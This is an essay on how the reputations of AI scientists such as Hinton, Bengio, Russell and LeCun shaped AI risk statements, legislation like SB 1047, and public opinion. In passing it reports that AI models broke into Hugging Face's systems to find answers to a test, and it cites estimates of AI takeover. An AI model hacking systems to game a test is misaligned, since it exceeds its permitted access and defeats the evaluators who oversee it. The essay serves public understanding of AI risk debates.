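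Someone who criticises the work that made him famous is more believable than someone who promotes it. But Hinton was 75, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs Godfather of AI cautions misuse of AI* described him as retired, so he was giving up less than a mid-career researcher would have.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) introduced the signatories by their credentials. They included three Turing Award winners, the two most cited computer scientists and people who had written standard textbooks. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed.

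Politicians soon used the statement. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, responded that he was "looking very carefully" at the risk (STV News, *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*). In September the president of the European Commission, von der Leyen (2023), in *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20*, called it telling that "even the makers and inventors of AI" wanted regulation. Days later, von der Leyen (2023) quoted the statement in full to the European Parliament and proposed a global scientific panel on AI, modelled on the one for climate change. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, also quoted it when he announced an AI Safety Institute that October.

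These speeches show that politicians used the statement to justify their plans, but they are weaker evidence that the plans came from it. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021. Britain had announced a £100 million AI taskforce in April 2023, a week before Hinton's resignation became public. Sunak had already discussed existential threats with the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, according to a government account reproduced in the forum post *Rishi Sunak mentions "existential threats" in talk with OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic CEOs* (2023). The statement may have helped turn the taskforce into a permanent institute, but British interest in the subject predated it.

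Bengio's role in the taskforce is easier to trace to his reputation. Donelan announced in *Science and Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan's speech at Guildhall* that the taskforce had recruited "one of the Godfathers of AI" to guide its work. She also named two partners from the AI safety community, ARC Evals and the Center for AI Safety, so less famous people were involved too. This access had limits. Sunak funded testing but asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand, Computer Weekly reported.

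The scientists' influence also can't be separated from the executives'. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* opened with the industry leaders and named the company chiefs before Hinton and Bengio. A prime minister might reasonably have been more struck by the executives' warning than by the professors', because the executives were selling the technology.

The effect on the public seems to have been small. Jamie E and Moss (2023), in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, polled 2,407 American adults three days after the statement came out. They estimated that 59% of the population agreed with it and 26% disagreed. But 68% worried about AI only a little or not at all, compared with 71% in mid-April, before Hinton's resignation and the statement. A person picked at random from the later poll had a 52% chance of being more worried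 than one picked at random from the earlier poll; 50% would have meant no change.

Many people were already worried about AI. The press release cited an earlier poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. The Christian Science Monitor reported that Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office until that February, credited chatbots with making AI a national conversation. Some signatories had helped build those chatbots, so their work may have alarmed the public more than their warning did.

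### Senate testimony and the International AI Safety Report

In July 2023 Bengio and Russell testified before a US Senate subcommittee with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Bengio told the senators that human-level AI might be only a few years away, though he had once expected it to take decades or longer. Russell proposed a right to know whether one is talking to a machine, and an off switch that would operate if an AI system broke into other computers or copied itself.

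Six weeks later the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a plan for an independent body to license the most powerful AI systems. The plan resembled what the scientists had asked for, but the senators already had the idea, because Sam Altman of OpenAI had proposed a licensing agency to the same subcommittee in May. That Congress did not enact the plan. Russell's off switch looks more sensible now than it may have then, because in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to a test.

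Bengio got a more lasting position from the summit that Sunak held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The governments there agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI, and Britain asked Bengio to chair it. The first full International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025, with 96 contributors and an advisory panel that included nominees from 30 countries. A second edition followed in February 2026. The report summarises the evidence, including what experts disagree about, and makes no policy recommendations.

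The report would probably have existed without Bengio, since several governments wanted one, but his reputation made him an obvious choice to lead it. The report gives officials a shared account of the evidence without obliging them to do anything. Within two weeks of the first edition, US Vice President JD Vance told the next summit, in Paris, that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety.

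### From the superintelligence statement to Dublin

In October 2025, Hinton, Bengio and Russell went much further, signing a Future of Life Institute statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Other signatories included Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. Tens of thousands of people signed within days.

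No government is known to have adopted the ban. Many Americans already supported something like it. In Bryson Gillette's poll for the institute, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 64% of 2,000 American adults thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, at least until someone had confirmed that people could control it. The interviews ended more than two weeks before the statement appeared, so the statement did not create this opinion.

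By September 2026 the Hugging Face break-in and a series of resignations from AI companies had made people more worried. Bengio told AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed treaties like those for nuclear weapons. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* also reported that Trump had dismissed such warnings as "hoaxes" that Monday, and that von der Leyen had said on Wednesday she would invite the largest AI companies to discuss the pace of development. Neither seems to have been responding to Bengio specifically. By November he wanted companies to stop building ever more capable systems, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

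Hinton, meanwhile, published a paper in October with OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, who signed in a personal capacity. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), they asked governments to place auditors inside the leading companies and require those companies to report how much of their AI research they had automated. They also wanted emergency plans ready in case AI began to improve itself very quickly.

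On 13 November Hinton took part in a meeting in Dublin where EU leaders discussed AI as a separate subject for the first time. Two days earlier he said he had been telling people that AI might become smarter than humans within 10 years, but that Paul Christiano was now talking about 18 months. Hinton found this terrifying and planned to tell the leaders. Christiano, who had joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, had just spoken in Toronto in a lecture series named after Hinton. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026), Christiano thought the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly even if companies built as fast as they could. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years at 15%.

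This reversed the usual direction of deference. Hinton, a Nobel laureate, was repeating the forecast of a younger man who had spent years in the alignment community, and was using his own fame to reach people who might never have heard of Christiano. In a new documentary, Hinton said that his reputation made him a spokesman and that he had a duty to use it, according to Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*.

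Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) reported that the leaders had come mostly to discuss catching up with the United States and China, and that a dispute over peace talks in Ukraine threatened to dominate the day. The other invited speaker was the head of Mistral, a French AI company. The only known result is that AI will be back on the agenda on 5 February 2027, according to NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı. "İnsanlık kontrolünü 3 yılda kaybedebilir* (2026). The leaders might well have returned to the subject anyway.

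### Famous scientists on both sides of SB 1047

When California debated an AI safety bill in 2024, politicians could choose which eminent scientists to listen to. State Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan and to be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued a developer that broke these rules if its model contributed to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

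Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill in an open letter with the law professor Lawrence Lessig, calling it the bare minimum for effective regulation. Three other prominent computer scientists opposed it. LeCun thought the extinction risk that motivated the bill was an illusion. Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's deep learning team, argued that lawmakers should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, just as they regulate what people build with electric motors. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, whose ImageNet collection of labelled pictures had helped start the deep learning boom, wrote that the bill would harm universities, small companies and people who share their models openly. She thought developers would hold models back if they could be liable for what strangers did with them.

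Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, cited Li when she publicly opposed the bill. The legislature passed it in August anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, even though a small model could be dangerous and a large one might do only harmless work. He announced the same day that Li and other experts would help the state develop better rules.

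Li's appointment clearly followed from her standing, but it is less clear whether she caused the veto. Google, Meta and OpenAI had also opposed the bill, as had major investors and several members of Congress. A governor worried about California's technology industry could have vetoed it anyway and then found it convenient to cite a distinguished scientist.

California eventually adopted a weaker version of what Hinton and Bengio wanted, partly through the work of Li, who had opposed them. In June 2025, her group recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices and that the state protect whistleblowers. Wiener drew on the group's work for a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. The law requires companies building the most powerful models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

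### What a layperson can do when experts disagree

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun disagreed about SB 1047 but had shared the same prize, so a Californian could not have used prizes to decide whom to believe. In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested five kinds of evidence that a layperson in this position can look at: how well each expert answers the other's arguments, how many other experts agree, what credentials each has, what interests or biases might affect them, and how often they have been right before.

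Interests are the easiest to check. LeCun worked for Meta, which opposed the bill. Li had started a company with money from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that campaigned against the bill, and Ng ran an AI investment fund. Hinton had no employer to protect, though his new public role depended on the danger being real. In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025) finds self-interest too glib an explanation for the disagreement, because many worried researchers have given up fortunes and sceptics have a greater interest in staying alive than in making money. He thinks the two sides sincerely hold different assumptions.

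Counting experts is hard because someone has to decide who qualifies. A commenter in the EA Forum discussion *Is there an equally high level of expert consensus* points out that AI risk is not an established field like climate science, and that technical researchers work on particular problems rather than forecasting how AI will affect the world. Nielsen tells a relevant story about Admiral William Leahy, who told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, "and I speak as an expert in explosives".

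Surveys are still better than a list of famous names. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses a survey of AI researchers in which half the respondents put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5% or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part because he thought many of the questions were written from the worried side's point of view. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026), 272 experts judged each of 24 risks more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes.

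*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that those who knew least about basic ideas in AI safety were also the least worried. This could mean that the arguments persuade people who study them, or equally that people who are already worried are the ones who study them. Anyone using this result to discount LeCun would first have to show that he doesn't know the arguments, which he debated with Russell and Bengio in 2019.

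Suppose a layperson gives up on choosing and tries to split the difference. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. LeCun thinks the chance is effectively zero, so call it 0.01%. The ordinary average is about 5%. But another common method is to multiply the two people's odds and take the square root:

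√(0.1/0.9 × 0.0001/0.9999) ≈ 0.0033

That is a chance of about 0.33%, which is 15 times lower. The instruction "give both experts equal weight" is therefore incomplete, although both answers are far too high to ignore when the outcome is everyone's death.

It is better to ask separately whether AI might kill everyone, whether SB 1047 would have made that less likely, and how much it would have burdened universities. Hinton knows a great deal about how neural networks learn, which is relevant to whether machines will overtake people, but he has no special knowledge of liability law. Li's experience of running a university laboratory made her worth listening to on the burden to universities, and someone could accept what she wrote about it while agreeing with Hinton about the danger. They would still have had to decide for themselves whether the bill was worth it.

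### Whether the messenger changes people's minds

Nobody seems to have published an experiment testing whether the same warning about AI catastrophe persuades more people under Hinton's name than under an unknown researcher's. Campaigners often assume that a famous scientist's name helps. The nearest experiment concerns AI's effect on the environment. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans either no message or a short text on the subject. The text was positive or negative, and came from a scientist or a news outlet. People then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100. The table shows how much each text changed the ratings, compared with those of people who had read nothing.

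| Message | From a scientist | From a news outlet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Negative | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Brodeur and colleagues found that the content of a message affected people a great deal, but who delivered it had hardly any effect. Of the many outcomes they measured, the messenger made a significant difference to only one, people's preference for an AI-enabled fridge. With so many comparisons, this result could easily be chance.

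Hinton's name may still influence people. The news outlet was reporting what scientists had found, so both groups could reasonably have thought that the information came from scientists. The academic was also anonymous, whereas Hinton is a Nobel laureate. Finally, readers can judge a claim about electricity use more easily than one about extinction, and they may rely more on the speaker when a claim is harder to check.

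Real events may persuade people more than authorities do. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held that summer. In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, the researchers replaced them with the story of the Hugging Face break-in, which persuaded people much more. But the researchers also changed other parts of the script, and they reported neither the number of participants nor the size of the effect. The warnings also came from executives, whom people may trust less than scientists.

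The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested forecasts that transformative AI would arrive at dates from 2026 to 2060 on 2,440 American adults, as UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports. The earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs but barely changed their support for retraining or a basic income. If this holds for other kinds of warning, Hinton's 18 months may frighten an audience without changing what it wants governments to do.

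Extinction may also be a poor subject for a campaign, whoever talks about it. In message tests with 1,063 people, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found that existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while jobs and children did best. But a longer discussion may work better than a slogan. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people at a book talk at Harvard, and those who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their views the most. They had chosen to attend, however, and a survey of one audience can't separate the effect of the arguments from that of the speaker.

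The missing experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could show everyone the same paragraph about AI takeover and vary only the author's name and description. If about half of people would support a policy without a famous name attached, detecting a five-percentage-point difference would take roughly 1,600 people in each group. A more useful version would also show some people an equally eminent scientist who disagrees, because they will see such disagreement in a real debate.

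### Trust in scientists, and in AI scientists

In October 2024 the Pew Research Center found that 76% of American adults had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests. Transformer argues that credentials and peer review help earn this trust, and that AI safety researchers gave up some of it when they built their own institutions.

Americans trust AI scientists less than other scientists. ScienceBlog reports a study in which Americans rated AI scientists 2.79 for being unbiased, compared with 3.24 to 3.31 for scientists in other fields, and attitudes hardly changed between 2024 and 2025. This lower trust could help Hinton and Bengio, because they criticise their own field, or hurt them, because they helped to create it.

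In Bryson Gillette's poll, university AI researchers and international bodies were among those Americans trusted most for guidance on AI safety. One in five people trusted nobody, and the share rose to 30% among those very concerned about AI's long-term effects. Many of the most worried people probably did not become worried because of an authority, and a famous scientist may have trouble reaching them.

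### Citing Hinton and Bengio to outsiders

Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that a good argument makes its author's credentials almost irrelevant, and in 2022 that famous scientists from other fields would probably not do great alignment work. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published a book for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the book's website, introduces Hinton by his Nobel Prize and Turing Award, Bengio as the most cited living scientist, and Russell by his named chair and his textbook. Critics can fairly ask why Hinton's prizes should matter when he warns of extinction but not when he suggests giving machines maternal instincts.

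One answer is that a reader who can follow the argument learns little more from the speaker's prizes, while someone who can't follow it has to rely on them. Yudkowsky made an exception for such readers in 2007, so he can cite Hinton to the public without contradicting himself. Credentials can also persuade people to start reading. In 2012 Karnofsky complained that Yudkowsky's institute had no impressive endorsements, so it would be strange to criticise the community for mentioning endorsements now that it has some.

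This answer is right in principle, but people who rely on credentials need a fair sample of the experts, and the book's website doesn't give them one. All eleven people it quotes are worried. LeCun appears only in brackets, as someone who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, and the page leaves out his view that the risk is close to zero. Eleven worried experts could come from a field in which 10% are worried or one in which 90% are. The page opens with better evidence, a 2022 survey in which 48% of 738 researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, but only about 17% of the researchers who received the survey answered it.

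The page also quotes Hinton's personal estimate that the risk is more than 50%. Hinton has explained that he usually gives 10% to 20% instead, to allow for the opinions of other experts, who are less worried. Gregory Lewis recommended keeping both kinds of estimate, the personal one for discussion and the adjusted one for action. Quoting Hinton's personal estimate would make sense if the page also quoted sceptics, because readers could then weigh the different opinions themselves. Without the sceptics, his lower figure is the better guide.

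Campaigners can also cite people's signatures in support of a stronger position than the one they signed. ControlAI's *Top AI experts say AI poses an extinction risk* lists the prizes and citation ranks of people who signed the 2023 statement, and asks readers to support a ban on superintelligence. But the statement said only that the risk should be a global priority. Altman and David Silver signed it and went on to build more powerful AI. Hinton and Bengio did call for a ban in 2025, so the campaign could fairly cite them as supporting one.

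Expert opinions also count for less when they share a source. Hinton's 18-month figure is Christiano's, so an EU leader who heard it from both men would have only one independent forecast.

The simplest way to check people who cite a credential is to ask if they would accept it from the other side. Bengio already had his Turing Award in 2019, when he called fears about AI ridiculous. If his award is a reason for the public to worry now, it was a reason to worry less then, and LeCun's award is still a reason to worry less.
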